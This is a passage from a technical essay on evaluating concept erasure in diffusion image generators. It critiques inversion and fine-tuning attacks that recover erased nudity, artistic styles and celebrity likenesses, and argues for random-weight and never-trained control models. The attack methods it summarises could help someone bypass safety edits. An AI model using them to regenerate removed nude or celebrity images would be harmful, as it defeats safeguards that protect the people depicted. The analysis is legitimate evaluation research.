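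The distance from random noise also doesn't show direction. In the original model, Van Gogh seeds lie 578 from random noise and reference seeds 435, but the two sets are 867 apart, so they must lie on opposite sides of random noise, one set too long and the other too short. Dense brushstrokes and plain backgrounds could produce that difference without any knowledge of Van Gogh.

The seeds are also not always probable in an absolute sense. Rusanovsky and colleagues plot the NLLs for a model from which EraseDiff had removed nudity. Seeds for nude images average 24.4K, compared with 23.3K for random noise, so they are on average about 12 standard deviations from typical noise. They look likely only in comparison with the reference seeds, which come from everyday photographs and average 24.9K.

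### A church cut into patches

Rusanovsky and colleagues ran one control on the input. They cut a church picture into 8-by-8 patches, shuffled them, and put the result through a model with churches erased. The seed's NLL was 23.89K, about 7 standard deviations above the average for random noise, and the regenerated picture matched the shuffled one at only 15 dB.

The scrambled image got a less likely seed and a worse reconstruction, which they take as a sign that the analysis behaves sensibly. The result does show that the method doesn't give every input the same score. But shuffling both destroys the church and fills the picture with hard edges that almost no photograph has. We would expect a longer seed from the edges alone (it was about 132.9, compared with 126.4).

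Moreover, the recognisable church got the *more* typical seed in a model that was supposed to have lost churches, so the difference can't be a response to the erasure. If shuffling a photograph of a kitchen raised its NLL by a similar amount, the test would be measuring how natural an image looks, whatever it shows. To isolate the concept, the experimenter would need pairs of ordinary pictures matched in texture and plain areas, with a church in only one of each pair.

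In the last step of the control, Rusanovsky and colleagues put the patches of the regenerated picture back in order, and some likeness to a church returned. CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, gave the reassembled picture 0.29 for "church", compared with 0.32 for the original photograph and 0.19 for the shuffled one. A classifier's score for "church", however, fell from 0.99 for the original to about 0.0001 for the reassembled picture. Copying explains the likeness more simply than retained latent representations of the concept, which the researchers worry erased models may have. The erased model was reproducing an image of a church in scattered pieces, so knowing how towers and windows fit together would have helped it little. The arrangement came back because the experimenters knew the order of the patches. The model can evidently reproduce a rough likeness of a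 church without treating it as a church.

They also tried the reverse, starting from a seed roughly 100 times the normal length, with an NLL of about 80 million. The model turned it into a picture, and inverting that picture gave a new seed with an NLL of about 24K. The match was poor, at 19.64 dB, and they argue that reconstruction quality therefore guards against misleading likelihoods. It does guard against seeds that make the wrong picture, but it doesn't show whether an accurate picture came from the model's knowledge or from the input.

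### A thousand seeds for one garbage truck

Rusanovsky and colleagues' other main finding is that one picture can have many seeds. They start from an unrelated photograph and find a latent that the autoencoder's decoder turns into that photograph. They then adjust the latent over 3,000 steps so that the decoder produces the target picture instead, and invert the adjusted latent through the diffusion model to get a seed. Each unrelated photograph leads to a different seed.

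They used this procedure on a model edited with ESD to remove garbage trucks, and found 1,000 seeds for a single picture of a garbage truck. The average cosine distance between seeds was 0.71, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means unrelated directions. They suggest that complete erasure may be intractable because so many seeds can produce the same image.

The large number of seeds comes mostly from the decoder, so it is not strong evidence of a deeply stored memory. Under an ideal deterministic sampler, each finished latent has exactly one seed. The procedure gets many seeds because it first makes many finished latents that decode to nearly the same picture, before the denoising network is involved. Erasure methods don't change the decoder. If the procedure were run on a never-trained model with the same autoencoder, it would start from exactly the same set of finished latents and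 would presumably find a seed for each.

The comparison with the original model fits this account. The main version of the test used five target pictures per concept and at least ten seeds for each. The average cosine distance for garbage trucks was 0.71 in the original model and between 0.69 and 0.71 in the erased ones. Relative distances were higher in this test, reaching 6.57 for Van Gogh's style erased with ESD, but the original model already scored 4.89.

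The result still matters for defence, because a developer who tried to block an image by finding and redirecting its seed would have to do the same for every other seed that produces it.

### Memory as the ability to generate

Rusanovsky and colleagues have an answer to the lack of a comparison model that was never trained on the concept. They define memory as the ability to generate an image or concept, whether that ability comes from training on it or from generalising. Under this definition, the dog-face model that could reproduce churches would also count as remembering them.

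The definition is consistent, and it is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the model can produce a forbidden image. But it can't support the paper's stronger claim that "the erased concept information persists in the model", which is about what the weights contain. By this definition, almost no model could count as having forgotten a concept, because under an accurate, invertible sampler every image has a seed, whatever it shows. The likelihood condition was meant to exclude such empty successes, but a condition on the seed's length is too weak.

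### Inverted latents with and without words

M-ErasureBench, the benchmark in which Weng and colleagues found reproduction rates above 90%, varies the prompt and the model that computes the seed, but doesn't measure the likelihood of seeds. The original Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated the test images, 150 for each of ten categories. The table gives the percentage of outputs in which an object detector found the erased concept.

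| Source of the seed | Prompt | ESD | UCE | Receler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random noise | Ordinary prompts naming the concept | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Inversion with the erased model | Null text | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |
| Inversion with the erased model | "image" | 70.7 | 74.7 | 77.3 |
| Inversion with the erased model | "object" | 55.7 | 47.9 | 56.9 |
| Inversion with the erased model | The concept's name | 57.5 | 91.2 | 59.7 |
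| Inversion with the original model | Null text | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |
| Inversion with Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Null text | 89.9 | 78.1 | 90.5 |

When the erased model computes its own seeds, the rates are above 92% with null text, above 70% with "image" and above 50% with the concept's name. The word "object" lowers the rate at least as much as the name does, even though it doesn't name the concept, so the fall doesn't show that the erasure starts to work once words are involved.

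A better explanation is that classifier-free guidance, which Weng and colleagues set to a scale of 7.5, exaggerates the prompt's effect. With null text, the noise predictions with and without the prompt are identical, so guidance has no effect and the replay stays close to the inversion path. Any word can push it off that path. UCE's 91.2% with the concept's name is an exception, perhaps because UCE had redirected the name to something that acts much like null text.

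M-ErasureBench has no explicit control for supplied evidence. Weng and colleagues didn't test a never-trained model or a random-weight network, and they didn't report an input-only score. But their data include a close substitute for that score, because the detector found the concept in 96.1% of the original model's pictures, which are the same pictures they inverted. The null-text rates of 92.9% to 94.9% are only about one to three percentage points lower.

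The match also holds by category. For UCE, the rate is within three points of the input's rate in nine of the ten categories. The detector missed the concept in 8% of the input pictures of frogs and about 7% of the UCE model's outputs. For dogs, it missed 1.3% of both. Faithful copying would produce this match, but so would edited models that had kept all their original knowledge, so the result can't show which explanation is right.

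Learned embeddings, which contain much less of the image, gave more varied rates of 91.1% for ESD, 90.4% for UCE and 56.0% for Receler. Receler's training against adversarial prompts lowered the rate for embeddings, but had almost no effect when the seed already contained the whole image.

Seeds from another model give somewhat better evidence about the weights. When the original model computes the seed and the erased model generates from it, the errors no longer cancel automatically. UCE still reached 95.2%, probably because its edits to the text matrices barely change how the network processes null text. ESD reached only 57.3%, so its edit did alter the path. But the same ESD model reached 89.9% with seeds from Stable Diffusion 1.5. Weng and colleagues think those seeds fall outside the region where the erased model learned to suppress the concept. ESD's weights were the same in both tests,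 so neither percentage can directly measure how much knowledge of the concept the model retains.

Their proposed defence, IRECE, comes closest to removing the supplied evidence. Partway through generation, it uses attention maps to locate the concept in the latent and replaces that region with fresh noise. With null text, the attack's success rate fell from 92.9% to 35% for ESD, from 94.9% to 54% for UCE and from 94.4% to 42% for Receler. Much of its success therefore depended on the part of the latent that held the object.

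The remaining rates are still higher than those for ordinary prompts. The erased models may have redrawn some objects using retained knowledge of the concept. The mask may also have missed part of an object, or the surroundings may have suggested it, as a harbour suggests a ship. Giving the same partly noised latents to a model never trained on the concept would show how often the surroundings and leftover fragments are enough to produce the object.

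## What does the same attack produce from a network with random weights?

A denoising network with random weights takes less compute to set up as a control than a model trained without the concept. It has had no training, so if it regenerates a picture of a church, the church can't have come from its weights.

This is the control that led Xiang and colleagues to withdraw, in *TINA+*, the inference they had drawn from their earlier attack, TINA.

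### Regenerating a picture without words

TINA tests the idea that erasure cuts the link between a word and an image but leaves the visual knowledge in place. It therefore uses no words. Xiang and colleagues had the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 generate target images of nudity, paintings in Van Gogh's style and tench. For each target, the erased model computed a seed latent with null text, working up one noise level at a time. Standard inversion gave a first guess for each latent $z_t$, and 25 rounds of gradient descent then reduced

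$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fp}} = \left\| a_t z_{t-1} + b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\text{null}) - z_t \right\|^2$$

This loss is zero when $z_t$ satisfies the exact relation between neighbouring latents. The same erased model then generated an image from the seed, again with null text, and a classifier tested the image for the concept.

TINA produced nudity in 71% to 98% of the outputs from eight erased models, Van Gogh's style in 44% to 80% from another eight, and tench in 68% to 78% from five. Text attacks did much worse against the newer erasure methods. On the STEREO model with tench erased, for example, none of three text attacks exceeded 2%, while TINA reached 72%. Xiang and colleagues concluded that current methods "merely obscure" concepts.

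The attack's success depended heavily on how accurate the inversion was. For tench erased with ESD, the success rate was 30% with inversion guided by the concept's name, 46% with TINA using too few rounds of refinement, and 70% with full TINA. EasyInv, a general-purpose inversion method, reached 24% without text. Xiang and colleagues took such gaps as evidence that a precise search is needed to find the model's path to the concept. But the erased model's weights were the same in every case, so the gaps could equally reflect how well each method copies a picture.

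An accurate copy doesn't require the seed that originally produced the picture. Zeng, Suganuma and Okatani (2026), in *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, generated images from known noise, inverted them and compared the computed seeds with the real ones. Some of the methods they tested solve the exact relation that TINA solves, but by repeated substitution instead of gradient descent. On a model of celebrity faces, standard inversion had a mean squared reconstruction error of 0.029, and one of these methods reduced it to 0.00002. But its seeds were slightly further from the real ones, with an error of 0.88 instead of 0.80. (Two unrelated noise arrays would differ by 2.) Some of the seeds showed the outline of the person's head.

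The same method did bring the seeds closer to the real ones on models of bedrooms and churches, so the problem doesn't affect every model. But *TINA* describes the seeds it finds as the true initial noise, and a good reconstruction isn't enough to show that they are.

### Taylor Swift from random numbers

For the control, Xiang and colleagues replaced Stable Diffusion's denoising network with a randomly initialised one. They used 50 target images in Van Gogh's style and 50 of Taylor Swift, and compared four versions of the attack. The table also gives each output's similarity to its target, measured with DINOv2, a general-purpose image model.

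| Attack on the random network | Van Gogh detected | Taylor Swift detected | Similarity, Van Gogh | Similarity, Taylor Swift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard inversion | 48% | 86% | 0.725 | 0.695 |
| TINA | 60% | 88% | 0.769 | 0.730 |
| TINA with a changed starting point | 28% | 60% | 0.633 | 0.588 |
| TINA+ | 0% | 0% | 0.434 | 0.400 |

A network that had learned nothing therefore produced a recognisable Taylor Swift in 44 of 50 attempts. TINA's refinement also increased both success and similarity in this network, even though there was no knowledge for a more precise search to find. So at least some of the refinement's advantage in erased models probably comes from better copying too.

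The rates for the two concepts differ partly because of how Xiang and colleagues chose the targets. They kept only pictures of Swift that the identity detector already recognised, but they don't describe screening the Van Gogh images in this way. A style classifier may also depend on fine brushwork that a rough copy loses.

The finding undermines numbers that Xiang and colleagues had already published. TINA's rates for Van Gogh's style, the only concept in both papers' tests that has a random-network result, were:

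| Erasure method | TINA on the erased model | Difference from the random network's 60% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SPM | 80% | +20 points |
| AC | 74% | +14 |
| RECE | 74% | +14 |
| FMN | 72% | +12 |
| MACE | 72% | +12 |
| ESD | 70% | +10 |
| AdvUnlearn | 70% | +10 |
| STEREO | 44% | −16 |

The average is 69.5%, less than ten points above the random network's. With 50 images per model, a ten-point gap is about one standard error if we treat the two sets of results as independent. The 20-point gap for SPM is harder to attribute to chance. Comparing the results target by target would be a more sensitive test.

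STEREO's result is the most awkward for the original argument. *TINA* acknowledges it as a partial failure, in which the outputs kept the target's composition but lost the brushwork and bold colours. Xiang and colleagues still wrote that the 44% success rate shows that much of the visual knowledge persists. The rate can't show this, because a random network reaches 60%. STEREO's lower rate also means that 60% isn't a minimum for every network, because trained weights can make copying worse as well as better.

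*TINA* didn't test celebrities, so it has no erased-model rate to compare with the 88% for Taylor Swift. *TINA+* reports no random-network rates for nudity or objects.

### How much energy should a latent have?

*TINA+* tries to separate the two kinds of success by examining the path between the target and its seed. The check uses the sum of the squared entries of $z_t$, which Xiang and colleagues call its *energy*. Substituting the mixing formula used in training and expanding the square gives

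$$\|z_t\|^2 = \bar\alpha_t\|z_0\|^2 + 2\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\;z_0\!\cdot\!\epsilon + (1-\bar\alpha_t)\|\epsilon\|^2$$

The noise is equally likely to point either way, so the middle term averages zero. For a latent with $D$ entries, $\|\epsilon\|^2$ averages $D$. The expected energy is therefore

$$m_t = \bar\alpha_t\|z_0\|^2 + (1-\bar\alpha_t)D$$

Two terms contribute to the variance. The product $z_0\cdot\epsilon$ has variance $\|z_0\|^2$, and $\|\epsilon\|^2$ has variance $2D$. They are uncorrelated, because reversing the sign of the noise reverses the first and leaves the second unchanged. Multiplying each variance by the square of its coefficient gives

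$$v_t = 4\bar\alpha_t(1-\bar\alpha_t)\|z_0\|^2 + 2(1-\bar\alpha_t)^2D$$

The standardised score is the number of standard deviations by which a latent's energy differs from the expected value:

$$r_t = \frac{\|z_t\|^2-m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}}$$

TINA+ adds a penalty to the loss during inversion:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{eng}} = \max(0,\,-r_t-10)^2$$

The penalty applies only when the energy falls more than 10 standard deviations below its expected value. Xiang and colleagues chose this form because the paths they considered invalid had far too little energy, and a plausible path can differ moderately from the average.

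The imaginary network that always predicts zero noise shows how the energy can collapse. If a latent with 16,384 entries has an invented starting energy of 12,000, its expected energy at $\bar\alpha_t=0.5$ is 14,192, with a standard deviation of about 142. Inversion through this network only shrinks the latent, which leaves an energy of 6,000. The score is about −58, and the penalty is about 2,270.

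Xiang and colleagues saw the same kind of collapse in the random network. The latent's energy fell, when it should have risen towards $D$ as noise replaced the picture. This is probably because a random network's predictions are much weaker than real noise, so inversion mostly scales the picture down and generation scales it back up.

The penalty forces energy back into the latent. In the random network, this presumably conflicts with the relation that makes generation retrace the inversion, so the copy breaks up. A simple rule could reject low-energy paths after the attack, but Xiang and colleagues prefer to penalise them during the search so that the attack produces a visibly failed image instead of a convincing one that somebody has to discard.

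### The changed starting point

TINA+ also replaces the first tenth of the inversion, where the steps are numerically fragile. It adds fresh random noise to the target and inverts from there, which gives the path a starting energy close to the expected value. Staniszewski and colleagues had proposed much the same change in 2024 to make inverted seeds easier to edit.

In the random network, this change alone cut success from 60% to 28% for Van Gogh and from 88% to 60% for Taylor Swift. To finish the image, the network has to remove noise it didn't predict itself. A random network can't do that, but most trained denoisers probably could, whether or not they had learned the subject. Staniszewski and colleagues cite earlier work that describes the last steps of generation as "data-agnostic" denoising. So this part of the test probably detects general training rather than knowledge of a concept.

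Even with the better start, the random network's energy later collapsed, and only the penalty reduced the attack's success to zero. On the original Stable Diffusion, Xiang and colleagues found that the path already had a plausible energy and the penalty stayed inactive.

### TINA+ on erased models

Xiang and colleagues then ran TINA+ on models edited with twelve erasure methods, using eight of the methods for each kind of concept. The last column gives the average for UnlearnDiffAtk, the strongest of the five prompt attacks they compared with TINA+.

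| Erased concept | TINA+, average | TINA+, range over eight methods | Strongest prompt attack, average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nudity | 91.7% | 73.7–100% | 57.5% |
| Van Gogh's style | 66.8% | 46–74% | 46.9% |
| Church | 89.5% | 78–94% | 49.8% |
| Garbage truck | 79.3% | 66–90% | 39.3% |
| Parachute | 88.5% | 80–94% | 56.8% |
| Tench | 75.0% | 64–82% | 32.3% |

All five prompt attacks scored 0% for three celebrities erased with STEREO. TINA+ scored 94% for Taylor Swift, 64% for the singer Adam Lambert and 46% for Elon Musk. It also recovered parachutes from an edited PixArt model in 42 of 50 attempts. PixArt uses a transformer in place of Stable Diffusion's type of network.

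The argument for TINA+ is more careful than the one in *TINA*. Along a path with normal energy, latents are the size that the network handles in ordinary generation, so its predictions are more likely to reflect what it learned. An accurate reconstruction along such a path is therefore stronger evidence of learned knowledge than resemblance alone. The results support part of this argument. For Van Gogh, TINA+ reduced the random network's success from 60% to 0%. But the average for erased models fell only from 69.5% to 66.8%, so they evidently don't depend on energy collapse to reproduce a picture.

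This comparison is useful because collapse was a real artefact that the earlier attack couldn't detect. But an erased model, unlike a random network, has learned about edges, textures and faces, and how to separate a picture from noise. Any of these could explain why the erased model passes and the random network fails, whether or not the erased model retains Van Gogh's style.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends random-weight comparisons for research on how neural networks work internally. Its title refers to a brain-scanning experiment that appeared to find activity in a dead salmon. But the paper calls correcting such artefacts "a low bar", and lists less drastic controls, such as randomising one block of a network or using partly trained versions. In an erasure test, those controls could keep some of the general visual skills that a fully random network lacks.

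The 0% is also partly circular. Xiang and colleagues noticed that energy collapsed in random networks, built a penalty against that collapse, and then reported that random networks failed. This confirms that the penalty works as designed, but not that it would catch other ways of copying, such as those available to a trained network that had never seen the concept. They didn't test such a network.

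### A normal energy can still hide a picture

At the last step, the energy is the same quantity that determined the seed likelihoods in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, and it has the same weakness of depending only on the latent's norm. For a seed with 16,384 entries, 10 standard deviations are about 11% of the expected energy, so a seed with at least 89% of that energy incurs no penalty, however its entries are arranged.

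A sum of squares also can't measure the correlations that Staniszewski and colleagues found in inverted seeds. For SDXL, the strongest correlations within small patches averaged 0.036 in random noise, 0.155 in inverted seeds and 0.637 in the finished latents.

A trained model can also give normal energy to the seeds for pictures of things it never learned. We can calculate from the distances and angles Zhu and colleagues published for their dog-face model that dog seeds had about 94% of the energy expected of random noise. Seeds for human faces, churches, bedrooms and the two kinds of astronomical image had between 95% and 98%.

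The pixel-model seeds have 196,608 entries, so a tolerance of 10 standard deviations is much stricter as a percentage. Churches would score about −15 and dogs about −18, so the penalty would apply to both. A looser tolerance suited to that model would pass both. With either tolerance, the energy check does not identify churches as the unfamiliar subject, because their energy is closer to normal than the dogs' energy.

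The results on erased models also look like copying in other ways. For churches, TINA+ scored between 90% and 94% on seven of the eight methods, while UnlearnDiffAtk ranged from 4% to 98% on the same seven. Scores on a test of residual knowledge should vary at least somewhat between such different edits. TINA+ scored notably lower only on STEREO, at 78%. STEREO may have damaged either the model's knowledge of churches or its general ability to reproduce a latent with null text.

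Xiang and colleagues also report that the outputs closely match the targets in appearance and composition. They count a close match as recovered knowledge when it comes from an erased model, but as a false positive when it comes from the random network, where they use high similarity scores to show how badly the earlier attack failed. They justify this difference with the energy check, so a close match from an erased model is only as convincing as that check.

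Xiang and colleagues also compare TINA+ with Pham and colleagues' attack, which uses learned embeddings. With STEREO, TINA+ recovered Van Gogh's style in 46% of attempts, compared with 4% for embeddings, nudity in 97.5% compared with 16.9%, and tench in 66% compared with 2%. Xiang and colleagues take this gap as a sign that visual knowledge survives after an edit has blocked the text route. But a seed latent can hold far more information about its target than an embedding can, so we would expect the same gap if TINA+ succeeded by supplying the picture.

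### Clusters of activations

Both papers also report evidence from inside the network. Xiang and colleagues ran 50 seeds each for tench, churches, parachutes and garbage trucks through the ESD models from which those concepts had been erased, using null text. They recorded activations from a middle layer, averaged them over the image and plotted them with t-SNE, which arranges similar items close together in two dimensions. The seeds showed little grouping by concept, but the activations formed four distinct clusters.

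*TINA* says this "confirms" that the forbidden knowledge persists. *TINA+* says only that it is consistent with residual representations of the concepts. Even that weaker claim needs a control.

Each concept's seeds went through a different erased model. The four edits changed the weights in different ways, so the clusters may partly show which model processed the seed. Running the same random noise through all four models would test this. If the activations still separated by model, differences between the models would be enough to explain the clusters.

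The input is another possible source, because the seeds may carry information about their targets even if they look mixed in a t-SNE plot. They did in the dog-face model, where a linear classifier could tell churches from dogs by their seeds alone. The four sets of target images, generated by the original Stable Diffusion, presumably also differ in ordinary ways such as background, since parachutes usually appear against the sky and garbage trucks on streets. A network could respond to those differences without representing either object.

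Random weights alone might produce some grouping. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) examines sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to extract interpretable features from a network's activations. It warns that high interpretability scores don't guarantee that those features reflect learned computation, since a random network may preserve or amplify structure already in its input. Xiang and colleagues had a random network available but report no activation plot for it.

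## How does an attack score change on a trained model that never saw the concept?

A random-weight network lacks general visual skill as well as knowledge of the concept, so a more informative control is a competent generator that lacks only that knowledge. Ideally, the control has the same architecture, autoencoder, text encoder and training schedule as the original model, and the same training images except those that show churches. If the same attack scores higher on the erased model than on this control, the most likely reason is retained knowledge of churches.

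Unlearning researchers often call retraining without the unwanted data the gold standard, as *LoReUn* (2025) does. Fuchi and Takagi (2024), in *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning*, criticised earlier work for treating the original model's images as the ground truth, and argued for using a retrained model's images instead. They didn't train such a model because it would have cost too much. They also couldn't have removed the concept from Stable Diffusion's text encoder, which comes from CLIP, because CLIP's training data isn't public.

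### Choosing the control

The table lists four kinds of never-trained model, roughly from the weakest control to the strongest.

| Never-trained model | What it can rule out | Main weakness | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A model of another domain, such as dog faces | That reproducing the concept requires having learned it | It differs from the erased model in almost everything | A download |
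| A large model retrained on filtered data | General visual skill as the explanation for a success | Some examples escape the filter, and scale or text encoder may differ too | Thousands of GPU-hours or more |
| A small model retrained on exactly the remaining data | Leftover examples and differences in training | Simple images may not behave like Stable Diffusion's | A small training run |
| An existing large model, with an invented concept taught to a copy of it | Leftover examples and most differences between models | The copy learned the concept late and briefly | Some fine-tuning |

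A low score from a model trained on another domain would mean little, because a model trained on dog faces could fail to generate a church for many reasons.

With a small dataset, an experimenter can leave out every picture of one handwritten digit, as Pham and colleagues did, and be sure that none remains. But results on digits may not carry over to concepts such as churches. Digits share little beyond pen strokes, while a church has walls, doors and a roof like many other buildings, so a model that never saw a church can learn much more of what it needs to reproduce one from other pictures.

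An invented concept avoids the problem of filtering. The experimenter could design an object that has never existed, teach it to a copy of a working generator using rendered pictures, and then erase it from that copy. The original generator would serve as a full-size model that never saw the concept. But a concept taught so briefly may be easier to erase than one learned in the original training, such as churches.

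In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught small language models two sets of invented facts and then tried to remove one set. Their control went through the same training without that set. Each method also had to preserve the other set, because if the models had learned only the facts to be removed, restoring the copy from before that training would have counted as perfect unlearning.

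Even such a closely matched control is only one possible outcome of training. Low-precision training isn't exactly repeatable, and when Yang and Yeung rebuilt the control, nine in ten scores for individual facts changed by 0.93 nats or less. (One nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.) An erased model that differs from a single control by less than this may be no different from another model that never saw the concept.

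They also found that an unlearned model can match the control and still retain the removed facts. Many unlearned models gave answers similar to the control's on the phrasings used in training, but on new phrasings of the removed facts, their loss was on average 2.82 nats lower than it would have been for facts they had never learned. In an image test, the attacker should therefore use pictures and prompts that the erasure method didn't train on.

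Yang and Yeung set aside other invented facts that were never used to train any model, and compared each unlearned model's scores on the removed facts with its scores on the facts set aside. We could do the same for images by running an inversion attack on a church-erased model, with pictures of churches and with pictures of an invented object. If the model reproduced both equally often, the attack's success wouldn't require knowledge of either. This test needs no second generator, but the two sets of pictures would have to be equally easy to copy and to detect.

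### A generator trained only on photographs

For artistic styles, a fairly large model that never saw the concept already exists. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) built Blank Canvas Diffusion to find out whether a generator has to see paintings before it can learn to imitate an artist. The model follows the architecture of Stable Diffusion 1.4 but was trained on 9.11 million photographs.

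They filtered the photographs by caption and by CLIP's similarity scores for art-related words. One of them then looked through 10,000 random images from the filtered set and found art in 71 (about 0.7%), down from 315 in 10,000 before filtering. Most of the 71 showed sculptures, logos or installations, and none was a painting. At that rate, the whole collection still has about 65,000 images with some art in them. It could also contain as many as 2,700 paintings, even though the sample had none. For comparison, Ren and colleagues estimate that 32.9% of the images used to train Stable Diffusion 1.4 contain artwork.

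They trained the autoencoder and the denoising network from scratch. They used BERT, a language model never trained on images, as the text encoder because CLIP might have brought in visual knowledge of art. Training took 11,432 GPU-hours, compared with 150,000 for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

The resulting generator works, but over a narrower range of images. On a standard measure of how far generated images are from real ones (lower is better), it scored 12.12 on photographs like those it had trained on, compared with 17.74 for Stable Diffusion. On the everyday photographs of COCO, it scored 23.60, compared with 12.54 for Stable Diffusion.

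Ren and colleagues then taught it the styles of 17 artists, using 9 to 50 paintings for each. They trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, for 1,000 steps per artist. They also tried StyleAligned and StyleID, which need no training and apply the style of a reference image during generation. The table shows how closely the outputs match the style of the artists' real paintings, as scored by an image model trained to recognise style.

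| Test | Photograph-only model | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Artist's name in the prompt, 17 artists | – | 0.22 |
| Adapter, 17 artists | 0.34 | – |
| StyleAligned, 17 artists | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Adapter, 5 artists | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| StyleAligned, 5 artists | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| StyleID, 5 artists | 0.11 | 0.29 |

With an adapter, the photograph-only model, which had seen almost no art, imitated the artists more closely than Stable Diffusion did when prompted with their names. Participants in a user study preferred its style in 76.2% of responses. Ren and colleagues tried the adapter on both models for five artists, and the photograph-only model scored higher. So a good imitation after fine-tuning on a few paintings is not evidence that the model knew the style beforehand.

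StyleAligned scored much lower on the photograph-only model, and Ren and colleagues conclude that it needs a model with a background in art. They may be right, in which case the low score shows that the supplied picture isn't enough. But Stable Diffusion had also trained on about 66 times as many images, and its text encoder had learned from pictures as well as text. Either difference could help a model apply a borrowed style, whether or not it had seen paintings. Separating these causes would require training another model of the same size, with BERT, and with paintings added back to its data. A score near 0.47 would point to the paintings as the cause, and a score near 0.22 would point to scale or the text encoder.

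With a reference picture, the photograph-only model scored 0.22, the same as Stable Diffusion prompted only by name. On this measure, the picture made up for the model's lack of training on paintings.

Ren and colleagues also repeated Pham and colleagues' attack, using the same Van Gogh paintings to learn an embedding. Stable Diffusion produced his style from the embedding, but the photograph-only model didn't. This supports Lu and colleagues, who treat success with learned embeddings as a sign of residual knowledge. The evidence is thin, since it consists of example images for one artist, and the two models' text encoders again differ. Still, an adapter trained on those paintings did give the photograph-only model the style. An adapter can add knowledge that a model lacks, whereas an embedding leaves the weights unchanged and can only draw on what they already contain.

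### Did fine-tuning revive the concept or teach it?

In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) erased ten objects with ESD and UCE, then attacked the edited models by briefly fine-tuning them in two ways. They used a classifier to check new images for the objects.

| Erasure method | Original model | Erased model | After reversed ESD training | After DreamBooth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
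| ESD | 74.88% | 0.48% | 76.68% | 46.98% |
| UCE | 74.88% | 11.24% | 48.80% | 58.25% |

Liu and Zhang report 59.03% for reversed training on UCE in their text, but the ten objects in their table average 48.80%. For a cassette player, either kind of fine-tuning took less than seven minutes on one graphics card. They conclude that the edits suppress concepts but leave the underlying representations largely intact.

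DreamBooth, however, is designed to teach a generator something new. It links a rare word to a small set of pictures, and Liu and Zhang used pictures of the erased concept. A few paintings and a short training run can be enough to teach a style to a model with almost no experience of art, as the photograph-only model shows. Liu and Zhang didn't include a control model that had never been trained on the concept, so we can't tell how much of the result was revived knowledge rather than new learning.

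Some of Liu and Zhang's scores must include what the attack taught the model, or at least something other than retained knowledge. The similarity of outputs to Caravaggio's style was 0.226 in the original model, 0.099 after ESD and 0.971 after DreamBooth. Liu and Zhang attribute the excess over the original model to explicit guidance from the reference images, but still take the result as evidence that the style stayed latent. The UCE results also don't fit a measure of surviving knowledge, since the chain saw score rose to 98.5%, well above the original 77.25%, while the golf ball score fell from 68.5% to 15%.

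Their other attack reverses ESD's training. Given the prompt "church", the erased model learns to predict

$$e_{\text{building}} + \gamma\,(e_{\text{church}} - e_{\text{null}})$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength. This uses no pictures of churches, but it matters a great deal which model supplies the three predictions. The paper's notation points to the original model, although the text elsewhere describes the signals as coming from within the erased models. If an ESD model were its own teacher, its prediction for "church" would already point away from churches, and the formula would push it further away. The strong recovery therefore makes more sense if the original model was the teacher. In that case the attack passes on what the original knows about churches, and a never-trained model might learn it too.

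A fairer test is whether the erased model learns the concept faster than a never-trained one. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) makes this comparison for language models, using models trained on filtered data as the gold standard. Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, did it for images. They removed the digit 1 from a model of handwritten digits, and male faces from a model of celebrity faces. They then trained the unlearned models, and a control that had never seen the removed class, on 20 examples for 50 steps. If $p_t$ is the share of outputs that show the removed class after $t$ steps, their score is

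$$\frac{|p_{50}-p_0|}{|p_{50}^{\text{never}}-p_0^{\text{never}}|}$$

A score of 1 means that the unlearned model changed as much as the control. The four methods tested on faces scored between 1.33 and 1.53, so the models probably still held information about male faces. For the digit 1, five methods scored between 0.26 and 0.32, and gradient ascent scored 0. These models had become harder to teach than a model that had never seen the digit.

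A score below 1 doesn't show that the knowledge has gone, because an edit can also make a model worse at learning. Gradient ascent had badly damaged the digit model's images. Each score comes from a single run with 128 generated images, and the generators were variational autoencoders, an older and simpler type. Mandal and Gottwald also edited a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, but training a control for it would have taken too many resources. They mention that ESD was particularly resistant to relearning there, which contrasts with Liu and Zhang's 76.68%, but the attacks differed, so the results don't directly contradict each other.

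Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, fine-tune the unlearned model on ordinary images that don't include the erased concept, so the attack doesn't supply it. In one example, they removed Van Gogh's style from a model, and it generated that style again after fine-tuning on images without any Van Goghs. Their explanation is that many methods leave the weights close to the original model's and at a point where training hasn't converged, so more ordinary training moves them back.

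This is better evidence of retention than DreamBooth gives, because the fine-tuning images contain no Van Gogh to copy. A control model that was never trained on Van Gogh would still be useful, since the other paintings in the fine-tuning set might teach it enough to pass a style classifier. But we would expect the control's score to be low.

### Subtracting the never-trained score

Suppose we run the same attack on the original, erased and never-trained models, with success rates $O$, $E$ and $N$. The never-trained rate is the floor, the success we should expect without knowledge of the concept. The main result to report is

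$$E - N$$

If the original model does clearly better than the never-trained one, we can also report the share of that advantage that the erased model keeps:

$$R = \frac{E-N}{O-N}$$

A share of 0 means the erased model does no better than one that never learned the concept, and 1 means it does as well as the original. The share measures how much of the original's advantage remains on one attack, not how much knowledge remains in the weights. Erasure might remove most of a model's information about churches and still leave enough for a classifier to label its images as churches.

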